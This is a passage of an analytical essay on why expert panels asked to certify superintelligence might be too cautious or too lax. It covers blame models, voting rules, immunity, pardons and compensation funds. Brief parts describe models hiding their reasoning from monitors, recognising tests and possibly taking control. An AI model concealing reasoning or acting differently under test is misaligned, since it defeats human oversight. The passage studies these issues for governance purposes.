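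If society would accept a risk of only one in 10,000, C would have to reach 9,999 before the expert's limit fell that far. To match the limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year that Kent derived for colliders, C would have to be about a million billion. No legal system has penalties on that scale. An English court can imprison someone for life over the death of a single passenger, and it has no harsher sentence for killing everyone. On these numbers, shielding experts from blame would be a mistake, because it would raise the risk they accept from a hundred times society's limit to a thousand times.

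The model leaves out conscience, which probably matters more than law here. Most scientists would be horrified at killing people even if nobody blamed them, and an expert who gave even slight weight to the lives of billions of strangers would insist on a risk much lower than 1 per cent. But conscientious people can misjudge what risk is acceptable, as the Brookhaven physicists did in the first version of their report.

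An optimist about superintelligence could argue that society's limit should be higher. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe system would immediately prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save lives only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75 per cent of eight billion is 60 million. The assumption is extremely generous to the technology, and the calculation excludes future generations. But it shows why two honest people could disagree about whether a panel was too timid if it refused to certify a system with a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

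### Blame that disappears with the courts

Courts can punish an expert only if they still exist. In a bad enough disaster there would be no prosecutors, no claimants and no newspapers. If there is only a one in ten chance that they would survive a failure, an expected cost of 99 shrinks to 9.9, and the expert's limit rises:

1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

An expert who thought only about blame would therefore accept about nine times as much risk with a technology that could end civilisation as with one that could cause a scandal. She would also have a reason to test for the wrong dangers, because people could sue her if a system crashed the banks but not if it killed everyone.

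Her own death would also add to C, and it does not depend on any court. If she values her life highly, C may still be large without the legal part. But this is fear of the technology, which everyone else shares. It also might not make her strict enough. An elderly or seriously ill expert might accept a considerable risk of dying in a disaster in return for the chance of a cure, and she would be accepting the same risk for everybody else.

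Some penalties do not depend on harm, such as CGU's fine for the declarations at Brumadinho. A regulator with similar powers could punish a panel for carelessly certifying a superintelligence as safe before a disaster left nobody to impose the penalty, provided it found the carelessness in time.

### What refusal would cost

Setting r at zero is unrealistic. TÜV SÜD Brasil's staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused to sign, and public officials face pressure too. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that once the FDA's deadline for deciding on a drug arrives, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to criticise. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes phone calls from outsiders and supervisors who pressed reviewers to change their opinions in favour of approval.

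Some evidence suggests that this pressure affects results. Joseph Ross and colleagues found that later safety problems were more common among drugs the FDA had approved close to the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. Reviewers may have hurried, although difficult drugs probably also take longer to review and cause more problems afterwards. The safety problems took a median of 4.2 years to emerge, and by then a reviewer who had given in to pressure might have changed jobs.

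A refusal to certify superintelligence would be much more conspicuous than a refusal to approve one more drug. Companies that had spent fortunes on the technology would publicize the benefits the panel was withholding, and patients' groups might well join them. Although the people harmed by a mistaken refusal would still be impossible to identify, well-paid advocates would argue on their behalf.

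Slowing AI development can also lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete, by coordinating a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

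Amodei had seen the difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to one.

The plaintiffs would have to prove that four public statements amounted to an agreement, and it is far from obvious that they did. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, so a panel that Congress created by statute should be fairly safe from this kind of claim. The danger is greater for a panel that the developers set up themselves, or one whose members work for rival developers, because its refusal to certify could look like competitors agreeing to keep a product off the market. Many of the people best qualified to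 judge an advanced system work for those developers, so a government could not easily avoid the problem by choosing other members.

Politicians could punish refusal without going to court. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and his administration wants American developers to outpace Chinese ones. An American expert who refused to certify a domestic system could expect similar accusations. In the model, an r of only 9 would cancel most of the effect of her fear of a false clearance.

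### Refusing for lack of evidence

A panel might also refuse to certify superintelligence because nobody had shown that it was safe. To outsiders, this would look the same as a refusal motivated by fear of blame, and members who were afraid would have good reason to cite the lack of evidence instead.

In the model, fear of blame changes the highest risk an expert will accept but not her estimate of the risk, which depends on the evidence. If she thinks a system has a 20 per cent chance of failing, she refuses to certify it whether C is 99 or 9, and immunity from prosecution would not change her decision. Researchers such as Scher and colleagues, who think that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values, would presumably estimate the risk to be at least that high.

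The evidence available in late 2026 gives an honest panel plenty of reasons to refuse. One way to check a system would be to understand how it works inside, which is the aim of interpretability research. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of AI models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025). Neither decision shows that full understanding is impossible, and Anthropic's team changed direction partly to meet an urgent need for practical tools. But a panel should not expect a complete explanation of a model soon.

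A panel could instead read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which might eventually make up for the loss.

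A panel would also have to interpret developers' own safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive bad tendencies that nobody has noticed. It supports this claim with four arguments, whose headings use weaker terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a mistake, and the warning from Ord and colleagues about flawed safety arguments applies here too. The report acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. An expert with a limit of 1 per cent would have to decide whether "very unlikely" meant less than that. The report also covers existing models, not a superintelligence.

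Experts also disagree about what good safety research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then measured how often they preferred the same proposal in a pair. Before any discussion, estimated agreement was 53 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgments they were strongly confident in, and to 77 per cent in a final set of 92 pairs of proposals chosen because their scores were far apart.

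These figures do not measure disagreement about whether a system is safe. An AI model wrote the proposals, often several for the same question, so many pairs may have been hard to tell apart. Researchers who disagree about which experiment to run next can still agree on what the finished experiment proved. Some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, but others were about how well particular techniques would work, and a panel would have to settle questions of that kind before it could certify anything. Baig and colleagues found that AI models could not yet replace the researchers as judges, since the best model matched the researchers' preferences only 60 per cent of the time.

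If a panel met in December 2026 and refused to certify superintelligence as safe, lack of evidence would be enough to explain the refusal. Fear of blame would begin to matter later, if research lowered the estimated risk to a few per cent and members still would not sign.

### How the panel votes

The single-expert model does not cover a panel that votes. Midjord and colleagues analysed a committee whose members all want the right decision, but each suffers some extra blame for voting for an innovation that turns out to be harmful. They proved that if even the experts' combined knowledge might be wrong, any fixed amount of personal blame, however small, makes a large enough committee reject the innovation almost every time.

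In a panel that decides by majority, a member's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split, which hardly ever happens in a large panel. So a member who wants the technology approved can vote no, let the others approve it, and escape blame if it fails. If she votes yes, she risks blame whenever the panel approves something harmful, whether or not her vote was needed. Adding members makes her vote less likely to matter but does not remove the risk of blame, because the whole panel relies on the same science, which may be mistaken. Every member then has the same reason to vote no, and the panel rejects a technology that most of its members want to approve.

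The researchers found a similar pattern in the FDA's advisory committees. Each additional member was associated with a 1.3 per cent fall in a given member's likelihood of voting for approval, and that likelihood differed by 30 per cent between the smallest and largest committees. This was a simple comparison, and the FDA may appoint bigger committees for more doubtful drugs.

The result depends on how blame is shared. It holds if each member's share shrinks more slowly than one divided by the square root of the number of members. At exactly that rate, each member of a panel of 40 would bear about a sixth of what a lone expert would. If the members instead divided a fixed amount of blame equally, as they could with damages but not with a prison sentence, each would bear only a fortieth, and the proof would not apply.

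If certification requires a unanimous vote, no member can leave the yes vote to others, because one refusal blocks the certificate. Midjord and colleagues show that members who have shared all their information can reach the same decision as a single expert who knew everything they know. That expert would still fear blame, but the panel would be no more timid than she would be.

The proof assumes that everyone on the panel has the same interests. Real experts do not, and a unanimity rule lets the most frightened member block a certificate. Suppose 39 members would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent and one would accept only 1 per cent. If the estimated risk were 5 per cent, the panel could certify the technology by majority vote but not unanimously. For a technology that might kill everyone, giving the strictest member a veto may be a good idea, since the majority's limit could be far too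 high.

The order of voting matters as well. Until 2007, FDA committee members voted and explained their votes one after another. Since then they have voted simultaneously and revealed their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from around 45 to 26 per cent after the change. Members also asked each other more questions, shared the talking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics.

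The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, and a smaller proportion of the recommended drugs later left the market or received the FDA's most serious type of warning. Other changes at the agency around 2007 may have contributed, but the result is encouraging because it suggests that a panel can make fewer false clearances without refusing more often. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a separate study of these committees, found that deliberation made their decisions considerably more accurate.

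### Secret votes and new members

Simultaneous votes still become public, and a newspaper can print the names, as happened after Posicor. A secret ballot would protect members from this, though mainly by spreading the blame. If the public knows only that the panel approved, people will blame every member, including those who voted no. A member then gains nothing by voting no and hoping the others approve, so secrecy removes the incentive that makes large panels so cautious.

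A secret ballot also removes a reason to be careful, because nobody could later ask a particular member why she had ignored a warning. And the votes might not stay secret. After a disaster, members who had voted no would want to tell reporters, and prosecutors could question the rest under oath. An expert who expected this would vote much as she would in public.

Whoever appoints the panel can weaken the effect of fear without changing any rules, by choosing members who are not afraid of blame. In 2025 FDA head Marty Makary handpicked 12 experts who recommended removing warnings from menopause hormone drugs. Several months later, officials announced that they would remove the warnings. Zuckerman (2025), in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, criticizes such panels for lacking diversity of opinion. The experts may have been right about the drugs, but an official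 who selects every member can usually predict the panel's advice.

A government can also replace a panel that refuses. Suppose that a superintelligence is in fact unsafe and that each new panel has a one in ten chance of wrongly clearing it. If the panels judge independently, the chance that at least one of the first seven says yes is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Vale got TÜV SÜD Brasil to certify its dam after several other auditors had refused. Panel members who expect to be replaced if they refuse may also give in sooner, because they think they would lose their seats without changing the outcome.

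Fear of blame is unlikely to stop every panel from certifying superintelligence, because governments can keep asking panels until one says yes. The next panel could correct a mistaken refusal, but not a mistaken clearance if the system it released had killed the people who would have to correct it.

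## Protections for certifiers and what they cost

An expert who signs a certificate may fear paying damages, going to prison, or losing her job and reputation. Most protections deal with only some of these fears. They can also make experts less careful, because a lazy expert may read the test results only out of fear of the same consequences that worry an honest one.

### Absolute immunity

Few certifiers have absolute immunity, which bars lawsuits and prosecutions no matter how badly the expert behaved. UN experts have nearly absolute immunity, though the Secretary-General can waive it. American judges must also dismiss negligence claims over officials' policy judgments, even if the officials abused their discretion.

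Absolute immunity would prevent courts from ruining a certifier, but her employer could still dismiss her and strangers could still threaten her. The OECD's *Scientific advice in crises* (2022), a summary of a workshop on the Covid-19 pandemic, reports that people abused scientific advisers on social media during the pandemic and physically threatened some of them.

Absolute immunity also protects dishonest experts. An inspector who took a bribe to pass a school lift would be as protected as one who misread a gauge. Defenders of absolute immunity can reply that any exception gives claimants something to allege, and that an honest expert may then spend years proving her honesty. That burden is real, as Cumaraswamy found in Malaysia, but a court could reduce it by deciding at the start of a case whether the exception applies, as the International Court of Justice told national courts to do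 with UN immunity.

### Immunity for honest mistakes

California gives a narrower immunity to engineers who inspect buildings after a disaster. A city hit by an earthquake may have thousands of damaged buildings and only a few inspectors, and families need to know whether they can go home. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, the state's structural engineers began planning with its emergency office to use private engineers as volunteers. Cal OES's *Post-Disaster Safety Assessment Program* (2015) describes the programme.

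A volunteer registers with the state and agrees to be available for five days without pay. The city that needs help makes her a deputy building inspector so she can post official placards. She usually works with a partner, and they mark each building as apparently safe, restricted in use or obviously unsafe. If someone requests a closer look, a larger team examines the whole structure. The volunteers do not check whether a building meets the building code or estimate what repairs would cost.

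In California, an engineer who inspects a building after a declared emergency is not liable for deaths, injuries or property damage caused by a "good faith but negligent inspection", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6706*. An official must have requested the inspection, and the building must be publicly owned or used as housing. BPELSG's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) limits the immunity to inspections within 30 days of the declared emergency and excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Architects have a similar immunity, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

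The protection therefore covers an engineer who misses a cracked column in poor light, but probably not one who posts a placard without leaving her car. It applies to negligence claims, so an engineer could still be prosecuted.

Lawyers for a bereaved family would describe any mistake as gross negligence, and a jury that knew about the deaths might agree. Written procedures reduce this risk. California's volunteers use standard forms and train in a set method, so an engineer can show that she carried out each step. Cal OES warns that the volunteers' protection applies only to work the city assigned. An engineer who gave a neighbour her opinion of another house could lose that protection.

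The immunity makes sense partly because delay does obvious harm and a mistake affects one building. An AI panel would have much more time, and its mistakes could affect everyone. California also excludes anyone who expects to be paid, which would have ruled out the engineers at Brumadinho. A panel might need full-time members, who would have to be paid, but their salaries could come from public money rather than from the developer.

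### Paying the expert's bills

An indemnity is much better for victims than an immunity, because it leaves them someone to sue and money to collect. It removes the expert's fear of bankruptcy, but not the years of litigation or the risk of prison. Its terms can also be narrow, as they were in Britain's EWS1 policies.

People tend to take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. Private insurers deal with this by making the policyholder pay the first part of any claim and refusing cover to those who claim too often. An insurer with its own money at stake may also ask a certifier useful questions before she signs. An unlimited government indemnity removes that check unless the government itself audits the work.

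### The OECD's advice on liability

OECD members proposed a project on scientific advice at a meeting in Stockholm in October 2012, the month of the L'Aquila convictions, and approved it the following spring. More than 25 experts from 16 countries and several international organisations took part. Japan and the Netherlands led the work on how governments organise advice, and Germany and Italy led the work on liability, which included a workshop in Berlin in February 2014.

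In October 2014, Sgard reported that an adviser's legal exposure depended on the type of advisory body, the adviser's own status, the country, and whether the case was civil or criminal. Two scientists who gave the same advice on the same panel could therefore face different consequences. He warned that scientists might change their behaviour for fear of prosecution. To reduce that risk, he suggested that every advisory body record its members' legal liabilities, adopt clear procedures, deal with conflicts of interest and train members to communicate. Such training might have helped De Bernardinis more than immunity would have.

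In its final report, *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* (April 2015), the OECD asked governments to separate advising from deciding as far as possible and to verify the interests that advisers declare. Reillon (2015), in *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union*, explains that clearer responsibilities were meant to prevent confusion and keep scientists willing to serve. The OECD also criticised advisory bodies for assuming that their job ends once they deliver their advice. Piotrowski, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, noted that temporary groups then disband, leaving nobody accountable for the advice.

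The OECD returned to the subject in 2018 with *Scientific Advice During Crises*, which lists potentially serious liabilities for individual scientists among the barriers to cooperation between countries. It adds that reducing legal risk is not enough, because many universities give academics no credit for advising governments. The OECD's *Providing science advice to policy makers during COVID-19* (2020) also advises defining liability in advance.

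Uncertainty about liability can deter experts from certifying a technology. The rating agencies pulled back in 2010 partly because they could not assess their new exposure, and insurers find it easier to price a risk they understand. But defining a liability does not reduce it, and an expert who learns exactly how she could go to prison may be more frightened than before. Clearer rules would cost little, but the OECD's evidence came largely from interviews and workshops, so it does not establish how much difference they would make.

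### Signing together and recording dissent

Sgard also recommended that advisory bodies record minority views. Publishing one report under all the members' names keeps any one of them from being singled out as the person who cleared the technology, and including disagreements in the report lets members who objected prove it. Such a record would have been valuable after Judge Billi's verdict in L'Aquila, which made every expert responsible for everything said at the meeting.

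But a written dissent leaves the majority more exposed, because it proves that somebody warned them. The majority may press colleagues to withdraw objections before publication. Timid members could also dissent just to protect themselves, as in the voting model of Midjord and colleagues.

A panel can avoid some of this by publishing the reasons for a disagreement without the names. It might report that seven members put the risk above 5 per cent because they thought the system could recognise a test. Officials would learn something useful about the evidence, and the seven would get no credit for being cautious. But the public could no longer tell which members had judged well, and the dissenters could not use the report to show that they were not to blame.

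### Who estimates and who decides

A certificate of acceptable risk combines a scientific estimate of the danger with a judgment about how much danger people should accept. Governments can give these tasks to different people. *Scientific advice and risk assessment* (2017) traces this arrangement to food safety, drug approval and environmental regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, when a consensus formed that scientists should assess risks independently and policymakers should decide what to do about them.

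Under such a system, a panel might report that a technology has a 1 to 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a minister would decide whether to allow it. If the disaster happened, people could ask the minister why she had accepted that risk, while the scientists would answer only for the quality of their estimate. This seems fair, since physicists are not trained to judge how many deaths a new collider is worth.

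Too much distance between scientists and officials also causes problems. Scientists who never speak to officials may answer a question that is irrelevant to the decision, and officials may misread the answer. At the French medicines agency, advisers and officials used the division of work to shift responsibility for the drug Mediator to one another.

A minister could still avoid responsibility by claiming that she had merely followed the scientists' advice. To prevent this, the law could require her to publish, before the panel reports, the highest risk she would accept. Kent wanted physicists to agree on such a limit before anyone proposed an experiment. If a minister had set a limit of one in 10,000 and then approved a technology with an estimated risk of one in 100, everybody could see that she had chosen to exceed it.

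### Giving a probability

After the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's Civil Protection Department, which employed De Bernardinis, appointed an international commission on earthquake forecasting. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission reviewed many supposed warning signs, including changes in radon, which Giuliani had used, and unusual animal behaviour. It found that no one had yet developed a successful method of short-term prediction.

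Forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster in time and space. A series of tremors can make a large earthquake many times more likely, but the chance usually stays below 1 per cent a day. In March 2009, an official could accurately have told people in L'Aquila that a destructive earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, though this would have been much less reassuring than saying there was no danger.

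People then have to decide what to do about a small probability. Suppose a precaution costs K and would prevent a loss of L if the disaster came. It is worth taking if the probability p satisfies:

p × L > K, or p > K ÷ L

Suppose a family values the loss it would suffer if its house collapsed at €5 million. If the lost sleep and discomfort of a night in the car are equivalent to losing €50, the family should sleep there when the chance of collapse that night is above one in 100,000. If leaving town costs €5,000, it should leave only when the chance is above one in 1,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same forecast can justify sleeping in the car but not leaving town, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" serves people badly.

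Jordan and colleagues recommended that authorities use such cost-benefit comparisons to set the probability that triggers each level of alert, and standardise the procedures. An official who follows a published threshold has a good defence against prosecution, even if an earthquake strikes when the probability is below it. In 2011 none of the six countries the commission surveyed had a regularly updated national forecasting system. *Developing, testing, and communicating earthquake forecasts*, a 2024 review, describes systems in Italy, New Zealand and the United States.

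A probability also makes it harder to catch a bad forecaster. If she gives a 1 per cent chance of disaster and the disaster happens, she can say that unlikely things sometimes happen. For this reason, the commission wanted forecasting models tested continuously against what then happened. If a model issues thousands of forecasts of 1 per cent, earthquakes should follow about one in a hundred. Nobody can check a panel this way when it gives one estimate for one superintelligence.

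### Investigating without assigning blame

Aviation rules protect people who explain what went wrong. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use factual material that its investigators collected. If a pilot reports her own unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

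These rules remove some of the fear of speaking honestly. They do not prevent a separate prosecution, such as that of the Boeing pilot Mark Forkner, who was acquitted. Courts can still assign blame using other evidence, though relatives of the dead may feel that an investigation without blame lets the culprits go.

The reporting system may be the more useful part for AI, because it can collect reports of mistakes before anyone is hurt. A similar rule might have encouraged the engineers at Brumadinho to tell the mining agency about the drilling incident that happened seven months before the dam collapsed.

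### The Fauci pardon

A government can also protect experts after they have given their advice. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for nearly forty years, advised the White House during the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2025, just before leaving office, President Biden pardoned him for any federal crimes connected with his public service since 2014, although he had not been charged with any.

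On 29 July 2026 Fauci appeared before a Senate committee chaired by Rand Paul, who had publicly called for his imprisonment. Fauci refused to answer questions more than 100 times, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Republicans on the committee argued that he had lost this right because the pardon had removed the threat of prosecution.

ABC News' *Fauci's decision to invoke the Fifth Amendment tees up legal debate* (2026) reports that legal scholars disagreed for several reasons. A state could still prosecute Fauci, since the pardon covers only federal crimes, and the Trump administration had questioned whether Biden's pardons were valid. Anything he said at the hearing could also lead to a new false-statement charge, which a pardon for earlier conduct would not cover.

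The committee voted along party lines on 6 August to hold Fauci in contempt (Associated Press, *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt*, 2026). It was then up to the federal prosecutor for Washington or a grand jury to decide whether to charge him, according to The New York Sun's *Fauci Contempt Referral Easier Said Than Done* (2026). Three weeks later the case had stalled because administration officials had doubts about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026). Fauci had not been indicted when Battiston and Sitia defended him on 21 October in *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition* (2026).

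The pardon may well have spared Fauci a federal case over his work during the pandemic. But it gave his opponents an argument for making him testify, and testifying would have exposed him to new charges. The pardon did not help his colleagues. David Morens, his former senior adviser, pleaded guilty in August to conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*).

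A pardon protects honest and dishonest people alike. It also depends on who is president, so an expert deciding whether to sign a certificate could not count on receiving one years later. Supporters of Fauci's pardon can reply that it was the only protection left once politicians were demanding his imprisonment. That is an argument for arranging better protection in advance.

Battiston and Sitia warn that the best experts will stop advising governments if they see what happened to Anthony Fauci. That is plausible, but they give no examples of anyone refusing. They also point out that elected officials and other authorities, not Fauci, decided on lockdowns and school closures. Separating advice from decisions therefore did little to protect him from political blame.

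### Compensating the victims

Critics of protection argue that it makes experts careless and easier for companies to capture, and that it leaves victims without compensation. The last problem is the easiest to solve, because a fund can pay victims without anyone suing the expert.

The United States created a compensation fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it, and injured people do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a broader public scheme that covers injuries from all kinds of accidents. People it covers generally cannot sue for compensation, but the state can still prosecute those responsible, as it did after the Whakaari eruption.

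A similar fund for certified AI systems could charge the developer a fee for each certificate and pay anyone the system injured. The fee could rise with the panel's estimate of the risk, which would give developers a financial reason to make their systems safer. If a developer had misled the panel, the fund could recover its payments from that developer. Panel members could then have immunity for honest mistakes, and every victim would still be paid.

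A fund would not make the panel careful, so a regulator could also fine or dismiss members who skipped a required test or concealed a conflict of interest, even if no one was hurt, much as Notaro proposed after L'Aquila. Preventing capture would require separate rules, such as public salaries and a long ban on working for the developer afterwards. Someone would also have to enforce the ban, since Jean-Michel Alexandre ignored the French one.

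Even a large fund has limits. Modest payments after one moderate earthquake to the residents of Pohang would have cost more than 1 trillion won.

### Protecting an AI panel

Several of the protections are useful only if people can recover from a certified AI system's failure, as they could if it shut down banks for a week. Such a system might also kill so many people, or take control so completely, that nobody could put things right.

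| Protection | Fear it mainly reduces | Value against an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for honest mistakes | Damages, and prison if it covers prosecution | Little, since no courts may be left |
| Indemnity or insurance | Bankruptcy | None |
| Recorded dissent | Blame for colleagues' opinions | Warns officials before they decide |
| Separate estimate and decision | Blame for accepting the risk | Makes officials state a limit beforehand |
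| Blame-free reporting | Punishment for admitting a mistake | Can reveal near misses before release |
| Pardon | Prosecution for past acts | None |
| Compensation fund | Lawsuits by victims | None |

If people could recover from a failure, the most important protections would probably be immunity for honest mistakes and a compensation fund. A competent expert could certify a technology without risking her personal assets, and the fund would still compensate anyone injured. The immunity would have to cover criminal charges to reassure experts who remembered L'Aquila, but a national law could not bind prosecutors in other countries.

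Immunity is more dangerous when a panel decides how much risk to accept than when it only estimates the risk, because it makes each member willing to accept more, as in the earlier model. An expert who only estimates the risk might, out of fear, report 5 per cent when she believed it was 1 per cent, and immunity would reduce that temptation. It would not reduce the temptation to report too low a figure to please a developer or a minister.

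Protections against an irreversible failure have to work before anyone switches the system on. An official could first publish how much risk is acceptable, and a second team could then try to prove the panel wrong, as Ord and colleagues suggested for physics experiments. The panel could also practise on current models, for instance by forecasting how long testers will need to break the next one's safeguards. This would show which members are repeatedly overconfident while their mistakes are still harmless, though a good record with today's models would be weaker evidence of how well they would judge a superintelligence.

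Suppose the published limit were a risk of one in 10,000, and the expert panel, honest and with full immunity, estimated the risk at between 1 and 20 per cent. The official would still have to refuse permission or openly break her own limit.
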